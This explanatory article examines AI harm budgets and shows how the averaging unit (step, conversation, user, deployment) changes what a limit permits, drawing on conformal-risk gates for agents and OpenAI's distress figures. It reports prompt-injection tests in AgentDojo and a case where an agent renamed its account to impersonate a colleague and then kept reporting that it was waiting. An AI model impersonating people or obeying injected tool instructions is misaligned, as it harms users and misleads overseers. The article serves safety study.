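# How the averaging unit of an AI harm budget determines which failures are permitted

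## What is a harm budget, and what does its averaging unit decide?

A harm budget is a stated limit on how much harm of a given kind an artificial intelligence (AI) system may cause. It is usually a rate over a period, such as five harmful replies per million in a month. A company might set one for a chatbot or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by operating software tools), and a regulator might set one for a fleet of driverless taxis. Setting a budget assumes that a widely used system will do some harm and that someone has to decide how much is acceptable.

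The averaging unit is what harm is divided by or counted over, such as single actions, conversations, users, deployments or a population. The same failures give different rates in different units, and a system can stay within a limit stated in one unit while harm accumulates on one person, in one organisation or on one day.

A harm budget resembles the error budget that software engineers have used for years. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's book on running reliable online services, describes the error budget as the amount of failure that a service's target allows. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99% success can return 250 errors that day and still meet the target. Google treats the allowance as something to use, because a service much more reliable than its target has missed chances to add features or cut costs. A harm budget uses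 the same arithmetic, but leaving part of it unused need not be a waste. A harm budget also resembles a risk threshold, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines as a limit on estimated risk, in terms of how likely and how severe the harm is.

### What a harm budget has to specify

Besides its number, a harm budget needs an event, a unit, a period and a statistic.

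The event is the harm being counted, and it can be hard to count. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used a language model to search the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news-based reports, for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 fully matching entries for 2025. Three of those were composite accounts of many cases, and the 12 entries together covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 separate harms. A limit of 20 events a year would have been met if each entry counted as one event, but exceeded by a factor of at least 500 if each harm did.

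A budget's effect also depends on how broadly it defines the event. Koessler and colleagues recount that the US space-launch industry used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. It then switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The permitted total rose only slightly, from 90 to 100 in a million, but under the single limit one hazard can take up the whole allowance, more than three times its old limit.

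The averaging unit supplies the denominator of a harm rate. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a count of crashes or failures can't estimate risk without a defined exposure, because a system with more users will accumulate more failures even if it is just as reliable. Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur, and propose a template for stating it that names the subjects at risk, the opportunity that exposes them, the event and the timeframe. In their example, the exposure is conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the analyst asks in how many of them per calendar year the AI system encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

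Suppose one conversation in a thousand touches on self-harm and the chatbot mishandles 2% of those. Over all conversations, including those about recipes and spreadsheets, the same chatbot's rate of these failures is 20 per million. The rate can also be calculated over people, pieces of content or deployments, so one harm can have several valid failure rates. An analyst who counted affected users instead of conversations would count a person with fifty mishandled conversations once.

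The period varies by industry, with aviation authorities setting limits per flight-hour and nuclear authorities per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues point out that a shorter period calls for a lower limit, other things equal, because it covers a smaller part of the overall risk. The period also determines how concentrated harm can be. A limit of 1,000 harmful events a month permits all 1,000 to happen in one afternoon, while a limit of 50 a day does not.

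The remaining part of a harm budget is the statistic to which the limit applies. This can be the mean (harmful events per user), the share of units above a threshold (users who suffer at least one harmful event, or at least five), or the maximum (the most that any one user suffers). A limit on the average or the total is an aggregate limit, under which a low rate in one place can offset a high rate in another. A limit on the harm or risk that any one person may bear is an individual limit. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a weakness of thresholds with the service contract for Google's office software. The contract defined downtime as a user error rate above 5%, so an hour with 5.1% errors counted the same as an hour with 99%.

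### The common units, and the people outside them

The smallest unit in common use is the step, which is one action by an AI agent, such as a call to a software tool, or one reply by a chatbot. Many steps make up a conversation or, for an agent, an episode, which is one complete run on a task. The next larger units are the user and the deployment, which is one system as put into service by one operator, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot. The widest unit is a population, such as all the residents of a city where driverless taxis operate.

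Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, makes the choice of unit part of the definition of risk. R-BED is a framework for turning test evidence into a decision on whether a particular AI system may go into service. An assessor first fixes an exposure unit, "a request, session, transaction or decision", and a time horizon. For harm that follows from a technical failure, the expected loss per unit is then a product of three factors:

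expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

Suppose a refund system mishandles one request in 1,000, safeguards catch nine in ten of those errors, and each uncaught error costs $200 on average. The expected loss is 0.001 × 0.1 × $200, or two cents per request.

Srivastava also requires anyone reporting a rate to state its denominator, and distinguishes five quantities that are easy to confuse: everything the business activity puts at risk, the part of it the AI influenced, the decisions a failure affected, the decisions in which harm followed, and the extra loss compared with what would have happened otherwise. A hundred harmful decisions are 0.1% of 100,000 transactions but 5% of the 2,000 transactions the AI influenced. Srivastava offers the framework as a specification, and nobody has yet tested whether it improves decisions.

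R-BED's named exposure units are all units of activity. People are recorded in a separate register of consequences, which lists the affected parties and the reach of each harm. The separation is useful because an affected person, meaning anyone who bears the harm, need not be a user. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing risk from records of AI incidents, includes people affected only indirectly in its definition of stakeholders. For example, recruiters use a hiring tool, but job applicants bear its mistakes. If 200 recruiters use the tool to screen 50,000 applicants and it wrongly rejects 500 of them, the rate is 2.5 wrong rejections per user, or 1% of applicants.

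A designer can set limits in more than one unit. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a theoretical study of an AI built to make predictions, applies one threshold to each answer the system releases and another to the residual risk of the whole deployment.

### One total in three patterns

Take a service with 1 million users, divided among 100 deployments of 10,000 users each. Every user has 10 conversations a month, and every conversation has 20 steps. That makes 10 million conversations and 200 million steps. In one month the service causes 1,000 harmful steps, all equally serious, and they could fall in any of these patterns:

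- Pattern A: one harmful step for each of 1,000 users, scattered evenly over the deployments and the days of the month.
- Pattern B: 20 harmful steps for each of 50 users, two in every conversation they have. The 50 belong to 50 different deployments, and the harm is spread evenly over the month.
- Pattern C: one harmful step for each of 1,000 users of a single deployment, all on the same day.

| Measure over the month | A | B | C |
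|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful steps per million steps | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Harmful steps divided by all users | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Conversations with a harmful step | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.01% |
| Users harmed at least once | 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Harmful steps per harmed user | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Users with five or more harmful steps | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Deployments with any harm | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| Users harmed in the worst-hit deployment | 0.1% | 0.01% | 10% |
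| Harmful steps on the worst day | about 33 | about 33 | 1,000 |

A limit of five harmful steps per million treats the three months as identical, and so does a limit on harmful steps per user, because dividing the same 1,000 harmful steps by a different constant only rescales the result. Changing the unit makes a difference once the statistic also changes, from the mean number of harmful steps per unit to the share of units with any harm or the amount of harm in the worst unit.

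The ranking of the months then depends on the measure. A is the worst month and C the best by the number of deployments with any harm, because 99 of the 100 operators in C had none. But one in ten of the remaining operator's customers was harmed in a day. That operator's rate was 1,000 harmful steps in 2 million, or 500 per million, which is 100 times the rate for the service as a whole.

The table covers only users, but the harm may fall on other people. For example, the harmful steps in pattern A could be abusive messages about the same schoolteacher, written by the chatbot for 1,000 different users. Column A would be unchanged, showing harm spread thinly and evenly across users, even though every message targeted one person who had never used the service.

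### Two readings of "per user"

A limit of "one in a thousand per user" can mean either the number of harmful events divided by the number of users or the share of users who suffer any harm. In pattern A, both equal 0.001 because no user is harmed more than once. In pattern B, the number of events per user is still 0.001, but the share of users harmed is 0.00005, one-twentieth as large.

Criminologists have separate words for these. Ignatans and Pease, in *Crime Concentrations*, take a town of 1,000 people in which 100 people suffer 200 crimes in a year. The incidence, crimes per head, is 0.2. The prevalence, the proportion of people who suffer any crime, is 0.1. What they call concentration is the number of crimes per victim, here 2. The three fit together:

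incidence = prevalence × concentration

When incidence is fixed, prevalence can fall only if concentration rises by the same factor. Pattern B therefore looks best by the share of users harmed (0.005% against 0.1%) and worst by the harm each of those users bears (20 steps against 1). An operator who rearranged pattern A's failures into pattern B's would report a twentyfold improvement in the share of users harmed without preventing any failures.

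Real harm can follow pattern B. Ignatans and Pease found that 47% of the crimes reported by respondents to the 2014–15 Crime Survey for England and Wales were the second or later crime against the same person that year. They argue that concentration is the most important measure for fairness, and they criticize much early research for relying on prevalence alone. The survey's published figures understated repeat crimes because analysts capped a series of similar crimes by the same perpetrator at five, so fifty such assaults on one woman counted as five. The same cap would reduce pattern B from 1,000 harmful steps to 250 and leave pattern A unchanged.

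Drug trials similarly tend to count each subject once in their tables of side effects, as *Important Considerations for Signal Detection and Evaluation* explains, so a patient who has a reaction many times counts the same as one who has it once. This hides how much each patient suffered. It also hides evidence about the cause, because a reaction that recurs in one patient is, other things equal, more likely to come from the drug. Repeated harm to the same 50 chatbot users would likewise be a reason to look for something particular in how the system treats them.

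### From a rate per conversation to a share of users

Suppose an operator knows only the fraction of conversations that contain harm. How many users might that be? Let there be N users with n conversations each, and let a fraction p of all conversations be harmful. There are then Nn conversations, of which pNn are harmful. Every harmed user accounts for at least one harmful conversation and at most n. If each harmful conversation falls on a different person, pNn users suffer harm. If the harm falls on as few people as possible, filling every conversation they have, the number is pNn divided by n, or pN. Dividing both by N gives

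p ≤ share of users harmed ≤ np

where the upper end cannot exceed 100%.

Patterns A and C are at the top of this range, and B is at the bottom. In A and C, p is 0.01% and n is 10, so the share of users harmed must be between 0.01% and 0.1%, and the actual share is 0.1%. In B, p is 0.005%, so the range is 0.005% to 0.05%, and the actual share is 0.005%.

The same reasoning links steps to users. Each user has 200 steps a month, so a rate of five harmful steps per million can mean anything from 1,000 harmed users to only five, who would receive harm in every reply. A similar gap between steps and episodes arises in work on agents. *G-CARB* (2026) proves that harmless steps can keep the rate per step within a limit while the share of episodes with harm exceeds it.

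The possible range for the share of users harmed widens as people use a system more. If 1% of conversations are harmful and each user has 10 conversations, between 1% and 10% of users suffer harm. With 100 conversations each, the range is 1% to 100%, so the rate per conversation tells us very little about how many people are harmed. If harm occurred independently across conversations, the share of users harmed at least once would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the rate per conversation and n is the number of conversations per user. That share is about 63% for 100 conversations each. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the same formula to an agent's successive steps. But independence is an assumption, and the rate per conversation provides no evidence for it.

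Real users also differ in how much they use a service, which lowers the bottom of the range. If the harm falls on people with ten times the average number of conversations, the share of users harmed can be as small as a tenth of p. Hauer and colleagues report that the most active users of Google's office software are often 1,000 times as active as the least active. A success rate over all requests can therefore give the most active users 1,000 times the weight of the least active, and a fault that ruins the service for light users barely changes the rate. Hauer and colleagues instead use each user's requests to calculate that user's minutes of good and bad service, then add up the minutes across users.

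### The total and the pattern

An aggregate limit caps the average rate of harm but allows the harm to be concentrated in one category. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on this concentration for the separate fields in an AI agent's tool calls, and the argument applies to any division into categories. Let α be the limit on the average rate over all units, and let one category make up a share s of the units. The category contributes s times its own rate to the average. No other category can contribute less than zero, so this product is at most α, and the category's rate is at most α/s. The rate reaches α/s when all the harm falls in that category and the average is at its limit.

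Pattern C is such a case. The unlucky deployment accounts for 1% of steps, so an average limit of 5 harmful steps per million permits it 500 per million, which is exactly its rate. The 50 users in pattern B account for 0.005% of steps, so the same limit permits them 100,000 per million, or one step in ten. That is also their actual rate, and it amounts to two harmful steps in every conversation of 20. The average limit protects a category less as the category shrinks. For a single user among a million, the formula gives a permitted rate of 500%, so the limit doesn't protect that person at all.

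An average is easier to calculate because it does not depend on how harms are grouped. Expected losses add up whether or not the failures behind them are connected, as Srivastava notes, so an operator can calculate a mean without knowing whether harms occur singly or together. A rate per step can be calculated without knowing who the users are. But "dependence matters for everything beyond the mean", Srivastava writes. This includes the share of users harmed, the worst deployment and the worst day. To limit those, an operator has to record the user, deployment and day for each harm.

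Harm can also be concentrated in time without changing the average. A constant low rate of failures and an occasional outage of the whole site can produce the same number of errors, and Google's chapter discusses which is worse. Hauer and colleagues compare ten seconds of bad service at the start of every hour with six hours of bad service at a busy time once a quarter. Over 90 days, each adds up to 21,600 seconds. Users can retry successfully after the hourly fault, but they lose most of a working day to the six-hour outage. Hauer and colleagues therefore calculate availability over windows of many lengths at once, to distinguish a long outage from many short ones.

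To account for bunching, Srivastava's R-BED adds a second figure to expected loss. This is stressed loss, the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, such as the failure of a component that many parts of the system share. The assessor doesn't need to estimate how probable the scenario is, only whether the system and the organisation could withstand it. For the service above, an obvious scenario to examine is pattern C, in which 1,000 customers of one operator are harmed on the same day. Under R-BED's rules, a low expected loss does not settle whether that operator could cope.

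## What does a per-step limit permit in an AI agent?

A per-step limit caps the share of an agent's steps that do harm. An agent takes many steps in one task, so a small chance of harm per step can become a large chance of harm per task. If each of T steps independently has a chance h of doing harm, the chance of at least one harmful step is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ.

| Harmful steps | 5-step task | 20-step task | 100-step task | 500-step task |
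|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% | 99.3% |

A limit of 1% per step permits harm in about 5% of five-step tasks and in just over half of 69-step tasks. The same limit therefore permits more harm per task as tasks get longer. To keep the chance of harm at about 5% per task, an operator could allow 1% per step in a five-step task but only 0.05% in a 100-step task.

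### When steps depend on one another

If harm at different steps is not independent, an average step rate of h allows any share of harmful episodes from h to Th, by the same counting that links conversations to users. With h at 0.1% and 100 steps, the range is 0.1% to 10%. Independence gives 9.5%, so dependence can lower the share of harmful episodes much more than it can raise it. When it lowers the share, the number of harmful steps stays the same, so each harmful episode contains more of them on average.

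Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves that when step failures are associated, a strong form of positive dependence, the chance of at least one failure is no higher than under independence. For example, if two steps each fail 5% of the time, at least one fails in 9.75% of runs under independence, but in about 8.3% if the failures have a correlation of 0.3. Positive correlation between every pair of steps is not enough to guarantee this result. Li constructs two cases with three steps, each failing half the time and each pair equally correlated, in which the chance of at least one failure is 73% and 96%, compared with 87.5% under independence.

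Correlation has the opposite effect on safeguards that back each other up. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of harmful actions. Both miss the same action 0.25% of the time if their errors are independent, but about 1.7% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

Most evidence on how agents' errors combine concerns failure at a task, which need not be harmful. Ord suggested a baseline in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task, so doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish this, because the same pattern would appear if every task had its own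 constant failure rate and some tasks were harder than others.

Repeated runs of the same task suggest that failure rates differ widely between tasks. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In 83% of cases, a model's runs at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the outcomes were independent. If harm follows the same pattern, it will recur on particular tasks, and an average over all tasks will understate the risk to people who need those tasks done.

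*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long chains of dependent software requests, also found that assuming steps fail independently overestimates failure. Agents passed 74.4% of chains of 20 subtasks, while their success rates on the separate subtasks predicted 41.4%. Part of the gap may come from the grading, which checks the final subtask and only some of the earlier ones. In Zhao's own experiments, two open models were less accurate on the same first steps when the task asked for twice as many steps, largely because the prompt then contained longer lists. The task was synthetic, but the result is a reason to doubt that a step rate measured on short tasks holds for long ones.

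*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It describes outcomes as bimodal, meaning that a run tends either to go well or to derail catastrophically. A per-step average is a poor measure of derailments. If each run has 100 steps, and one run in 1,000 derails and does harm in 50 of them, those harmful steps are only 0.05% of all steps.

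### Conformal risk control

One way to enforce a limit is to put a gate between the agent and its tools. A scoring model rates the risk of each proposed action, and the gate blocks any action that scores above a threshold. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a way to set the threshold using past cases with known outcomes. For each candidate threshold, the operator adds up the harm that the gate would have let through in n past cases, adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss, and divides by n + 1. The operator then picks the most permissive threshold that keeps the result within the limit. With 199 past cases and a limit of 5%, the gate may let through harm in up to nine of them, because (9 + 1)/200 is 5%.

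The theorem guarantees that the expected loss on the next case is at most the limit. This holds even if the scoring model is inaccurate, though a poor model makes the gate block more harmless actions. But the past and future cases must be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix and their order carries no information. Li tested violations of this condition with models that classify network traffic and output a set of possible labels. In all 12 tests, calibrating on one dataset and using the models on another produced sets that never contained the true label.

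The standard theorem also assumes that loosening the threshold never reduces the loss. A harmful-step rate can violate this assumption, because a looser threshold may let an agent take many more harmless steps, which lowers the rate. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a weaker guarantee for such losses: the expected loss may exceed the limit, but by an amount that shrinks as the number of past cases grows.

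A "case" can be an action, an episode or something else, and the guarantee applies only to the unit the operator chose. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the action as its unit. It guards agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. It scores each proposed action against the user's original goal, carries out the low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a second model that can ask the user to confirm, tell the agent to reconsider, or abort.

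Feng and colleagues say a 1% limit means that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But their formula divides harmful executed actions by all proposed actions, including blocked ones. If the gate blocks half of the proposals, up to 2% of the actions the agent carries out could be harmful.

### The control-unit mismatch

In *G-CARB*, Yu and colleagues use the term "control-unit mismatch" for the gap between a low rate of harmful steps and a high rate of harmful episodes. They prove that nearly all episodes can contain harm even when every episode stays within the step limit. Their proof uses a limit α and episodes of K actions, where K is at least 1/α. In a share p of episodes, only the last action is harmful, and the other episodes contain no harm. Each harmful episode has a harmful-step rate of 1/K, which is within the limit, so p can be any number below 100%. With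 a limit of 5% and episodes of 20 actions, for example, 90% of episodes could end in a harmful action.

The proof shows only that the two rates are compatible. To see whether the mismatch appears in practice, Yu and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does an ordinary task for a user while the results from its tools may contain an attacker's instructions. They took 984 ungated episodes from each of two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and replayed the logs to find where different gates would have stopped each run. An episode counted as harmful if the agent completed at least one of five kinds of harmful event, such as a payment or private-data disclosure that the attacker had sought. They randomly split the episodes in half 200 times, each time using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it.

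One gate applied conformal risk control to the harmful-step rate, which was the first harmful event in an episode divided by the number of actions the gate permitted. It produced these results:

| Model | Step limit | Harmful-step rate | Episodes with harm | Episodes with harm, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
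| Qwen3 | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The gate met its per-step limit in all four settings, but in three of them the share of harmful episodes was the same as with no gate, to the precision reported. The gate lowered that share only for Qwen3 at the 5% limit, where 15.4% of episodes were still harmful. In the other three settings, dividing the share of harmful episodes by the per-step harm rate implies that harmful episodes were typically only about five actions long. The same share of harmful episodes would give a much lower per-step rate in tasks of 100 actions.

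Yu and colleagues also calibrated gates on episodes, counting an episode as harmful if any harm occurred before the gate stopped it. These gates kept the average share of harmful episodes within the limit, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Without a gate, the Qwen2.5 agent completed 43.6% of its tasks. Under a 5% episode limit, a gate that scored the proposed action together with randomly selected earlier records let through harm in 3.5% of episodes, and the agent completed 16.8% of tasks on its own. For Qwen3, the same kind of gate stopped 99% of episodes. The main method, which selects related records instead of random ones, performed about as well on this benchmark.

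The comparison does not isolate the effect of the averaging unit. The per-step gate scored only the proposed action, while the episode gates also used earlier records, so the gates differed in both target and evidence. Every gate used the same simple scorer with hand-set weights, and the 200 splits reused one fixed set of episodes per model. Nobody independently checked the record of harmful events. AgentDojo plants attacks, so 13.3% and 22.5% are not estimates of harm in ordinary use.

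The episode guarantee is itself an average over possible calibration samples and future episodes, so a particular batch can exceed the limit. As with any aggregate limit, the harm can also be concentrated in one type of task.

### Harms that no single step contains

Some harms arise only from a combination of steps. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an agent reads a private certificate, copies a field from it into a note, and later emails the note outside the organisation. Each action could be legitimate by itself. A reviewer who labels the actions one at a time would find no harmful step, so even a per-step limit of zero would permit the leak. *DreamGuard* (2026), a system for checking agents' actions, also separates immediate hazards from actions that look harmless on their own but contribute to later harm.

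Labelling the email as harmful solves only the counting problem. The gate also needs enough of the history to tell this email from a harmless one. Suppose a share p of episodes would end in a leak, and the gate's scores are the same in leaking and harmless episodes. The gate must then stop both kinds equally often. Yu and colleagues prove that to keep leaks to a share α of all episodes, it has to stop at least 1 − α/p of the harmless messages. If p is 20% and α is 5%, it has to stop at least three-quarters of them.

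The test used 80 constructed leaks, each paired with a similar message that contained only public information. A gate that scored only the proposed action stopped all the leaks and all the public messages. A gate that also used the chain of records connecting the private source to the message stopped all the leaks and none of the public messages. But using more history can cause false alarms. In a wider test with three harmless variants of each leak, a gate that used the entire history stopped a third of the harmless runs, while the gate that used only the connected records stopped none.

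Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a failure that came from how an agent's steps connected. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside the agent. If both count as harmful, about 2% of its steps were harmful. Had the agent given up after 10 turns of waiting, the same two actions would have been about 7% of its steps.

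### Dividing an episode's budget among its steps

An operator can start from a limit on episodes and work back to the steps. The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, states that the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the chances at each step:

P(any failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K

If an episode has K steps and a budget of α, giving each step α/K keeps the episode within budget. A 5% budget for 100 steps allows 0.05% per step. The bound holds however the steps depend on one another, but it is sometimes stricter than necessary. Li applied this equal split to systems that classify network traffic in one step and identify the type of attack in a second. The systems had a 10% budget for an error at either step, and errors occurred in 7.3% of cases on average. The tighter thresholds that leave budget unused also send more cases to a human.

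Li points out that under the union bound alone, any division with the same total gives the same guarantee. An equal split is therefore not always best, and an operator could give a larger share to a step that sends money than to one that reads a public page if the payment is harder to make safe. Li proves that equal shares give the best guarantee only under the stronger condition that each step's limit holds among runs in which all the earlier steps succeeded. A run then succeeds with probability at least (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_K), and equal shares maximize this product for a fixed total. The advantage can be tiny. Splitting a 10% budget equally between two steps guarantees success in 90.25% of runs, while a split of 9% and 1% guarantees 90.09%.

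Li's systems have a fixed number of steps, but an agent may retry, change its plan or wait. To use α/K, an operator therefore has to set a maximum number of steps and stop the agent there. If the agent instead draws on a shared budget as it works, the operator doesn't have to fix each step's share in advance.

### Limiting the tail instead of the mean

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) combines a shared budget with a limit on unusually bad outcomes. The system gives each step a harm score, based on rules and a language model's judgement, and subtracts it from the budget for the whole episode. Before each step, it samples several possible outcomes and averages the highest harm scores among them, giving the most weight to the worst. If this average exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the action and the agent tries another. After repeated rejections,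 for example three, the system ends the episode with a safe default response.

Limits use the tail because a mean can be low even when a rare run is disastrous. If one run in 1,000 costs $100,000 and the others cost nothing, the mean is $100 per run. The average over the worst 5% of runs is $2,000, and over the worst 0.1% it is $100,000. A tail limit therefore needs to specify which share of runs it covers as well as the maximum average loss, and a wide tail can still dilute a very rare loss.

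Pan and colleagues tested their system against direct prompt injection, in which an attacker adds instructions to the user's request. Averaged over four models, attacks succeeded 77% of the time with no defence and 45% with the full system. Replacing the tail measure with a mean raised the success rate to 79%, and removing the shared budget raised it to 86%. The tests support using both parts together. They are weaker evidence about rare disasters, because the attacks were not rare and the success rate did not account for how much damage each attack did.

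Rare harmful runs are also easy to miss in testing. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) proposes systematically searching the courses of action an agent is reasonably likely to take, instead of sampling a few runs. Its safety score is the share of probability that falls on safe runs, so the averaging unit is the whole run.

### The case for per-step limits

The main advantage of a per-step limit is that an operator can enforce it before harm occurs. Nobody knows whether an episode was harmless until it ends, and by then the agent may have sent an irreversible payment. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a model that can judge a proposed action before the agent carries it out. The same model can also identify the unsafe step in a finished run.

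Information about steps also helps an operator decide what to fix. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) combines the risks of individual steps using the formula used for independent failures. The combined risk is at least the largest step risk and at most the sum of the step risks. A run with a 30% risk might therefore have one very unreliable step or several moderately unreliable ones. The separate scores show which, and whether the problem lies in retrieving documents, using tools or writing the final answer.

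There is often time to intervene before an agent's error causes a failure. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The fault typically entered about 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A check at each step could use such evidence. Restoring the agent's earlier state at the end of the run would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, often because the agent would have followed the same faulty plan again.

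A per-step rate also depends less than a per-episode rate on where an episode begins and ends. If each step has a 0.1% chance of harm, an operator who divides a 100-step task into ten 10-step episodes lowers the share of episodes with harm from 9.5% to 1%, but the user's risk over the whole task stays the same.

These are good reasons to check every step, but the limit can still apply to episodes. The gates that Yu and colleagues calibrated on episodes accept or reject each action as it comes, using a threshold chosen to limit the share of episodes with harm. Opoku and Banahene also score every step but calibrate on whole runs. Their method allows steps within a run to depend on one another in any way, provided that the runs are exchangeable. Calibrating on whole runs requires more data, because a run of 100 steps supplies one case instead of 100. A limit of 0.1% of episodes requires at least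 999 past runs.

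## What does a per-message or per-conversation limit permit against individual users?

A chatbot can gradually harm one person over many conversations and still stay within a limit on the share of harmful replies or the share of conversations that contain one.

Suppose a chatbot sends a billion replies a day. One user receives 40 of them a day for 100 days, and half of those encourage a delusion. That makes 2,000 harmful replies out of 100 billion, or 0.02 per million. A limit of one per million would permit 100,000 harmful replies over the same period, enough for 50 people to have the same experience. Under a per-conversation limit, if the user keeps returning to one long conversation, all 100 days count as a single harmful conversation.

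### How heavy use affects the average

A per-message rate gives heavy users more weight, as a success rate over all requests does for Google's office software. If user i receives mᵢ replies and a share rᵢ of them is harmful, the rate over N users is

(m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + … + m_N r_N) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N)

Let rᵢ be user i's harm rate per message and mᵢ the number of messages they send. The average that counts every user equally is (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)/N. The per-message rate exceeds this by the covariance of m and r across users, divided by the average of m. The two averages are therefore equal only if users' harm rates are uncorrelated with how many messages they send.

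Suppose a service has 900 light users who receive 10 replies each and 100 heavy users who receive 910 each, for a total of 100,000 replies. If a tenth of the light users' replies are harmful and the heavy users' replies are all harmless, the per-message rate is 0.9%, while the average that weights each user equally is 9%. If a tenth of the heavy users' replies are harmful instead, the figures are 9.1% and 1%. Weighting by volume can therefore hide harm to light users and make harm to heavy users more visible. However, it gives little protection to any one heavy user. If every reply to one of them were harmful and everyone else's were harmless, the per-message rate would be only 0.91%, and in a service with billions of messages it would be close to zero.

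Time spent with chatbots is also uneven. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its first figures on teenage use in October 2026. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teenagers use it for more than three hours at a stretch. If 2% used it for three hours every day and the average was 15 minutes, that 2% would account for 24% of teenagers' total time on it.

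A fixed rate permits more harm as use grows. The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Daily Messages Surge Sixfold... Minor-Only Version Launching End of This Month* reported that daily messages had grown nearly sixfold in a year, so an unchanged per-message limit would have permitted nearly six times as many harmful messages a day. New users account for some growth of this kind, but OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people also use the chatbot more often over time. At a rate of one harmful reply in 10,000, a person who goes from 100 replies a month to 600 can expect six times as many harmful replies.

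### OpenAI's figures for users and messages

OpenAI has published rates for the same kinds of distress in two units. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave these estimates:

| Signs of distress | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, ideation or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
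| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures measure the state of users, not the quality of the replies they receive, and a person who shows signs of psychosis may receive an excellent reply. The figures therefore estimate how many people are at risk if the model fails. A harm budget would also need the failure rate.

The share of users flagged is seven times the share of messages flagged for psychosis or mania, and five times for emotional attachment. Dividing the message share by the user share gives the average number of flagged messages per flagged user, as a fraction of the average user's weekly messages. If the average user sent 35 messages a week, a flagged user would average about five messages showing signs of psychosis or mania, or seven showing heightened attachment. Most flagged users could still have only one such message while a few have hundreds.

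The suicide figures can't be used for this calculation because OpenAI defined the event differently for users and messages. The user figure (0.15%) covers people whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The message figure (0.05%) also covers implicit indicators and suicidal ideation without a plan, so some of those messages may come from people not counted in the user figure.

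OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates of such rare events. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, and a classifier catches every such message but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It would flag about 11 of every 10,000 messages, and ten of those would be false alarms. Counting by user can magnify the problem, because each person has many chances to trigger a false alarm. If everyone sent 100 messages a week and the errors were independent, a classifier that wrongly flagged one message in 100,000 would still flag about 0.1% of users each week, which is comparable to the user shares OpenAI reported.

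Neither OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) nor its May 2026 post on sensitive conversations updated the 2025 shares. ChatGPT's weekly users had meanwhile grown to more than a billion by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. If those shares still held, a billion users would include 700,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania each week and 1.5 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

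### From distress to model failures

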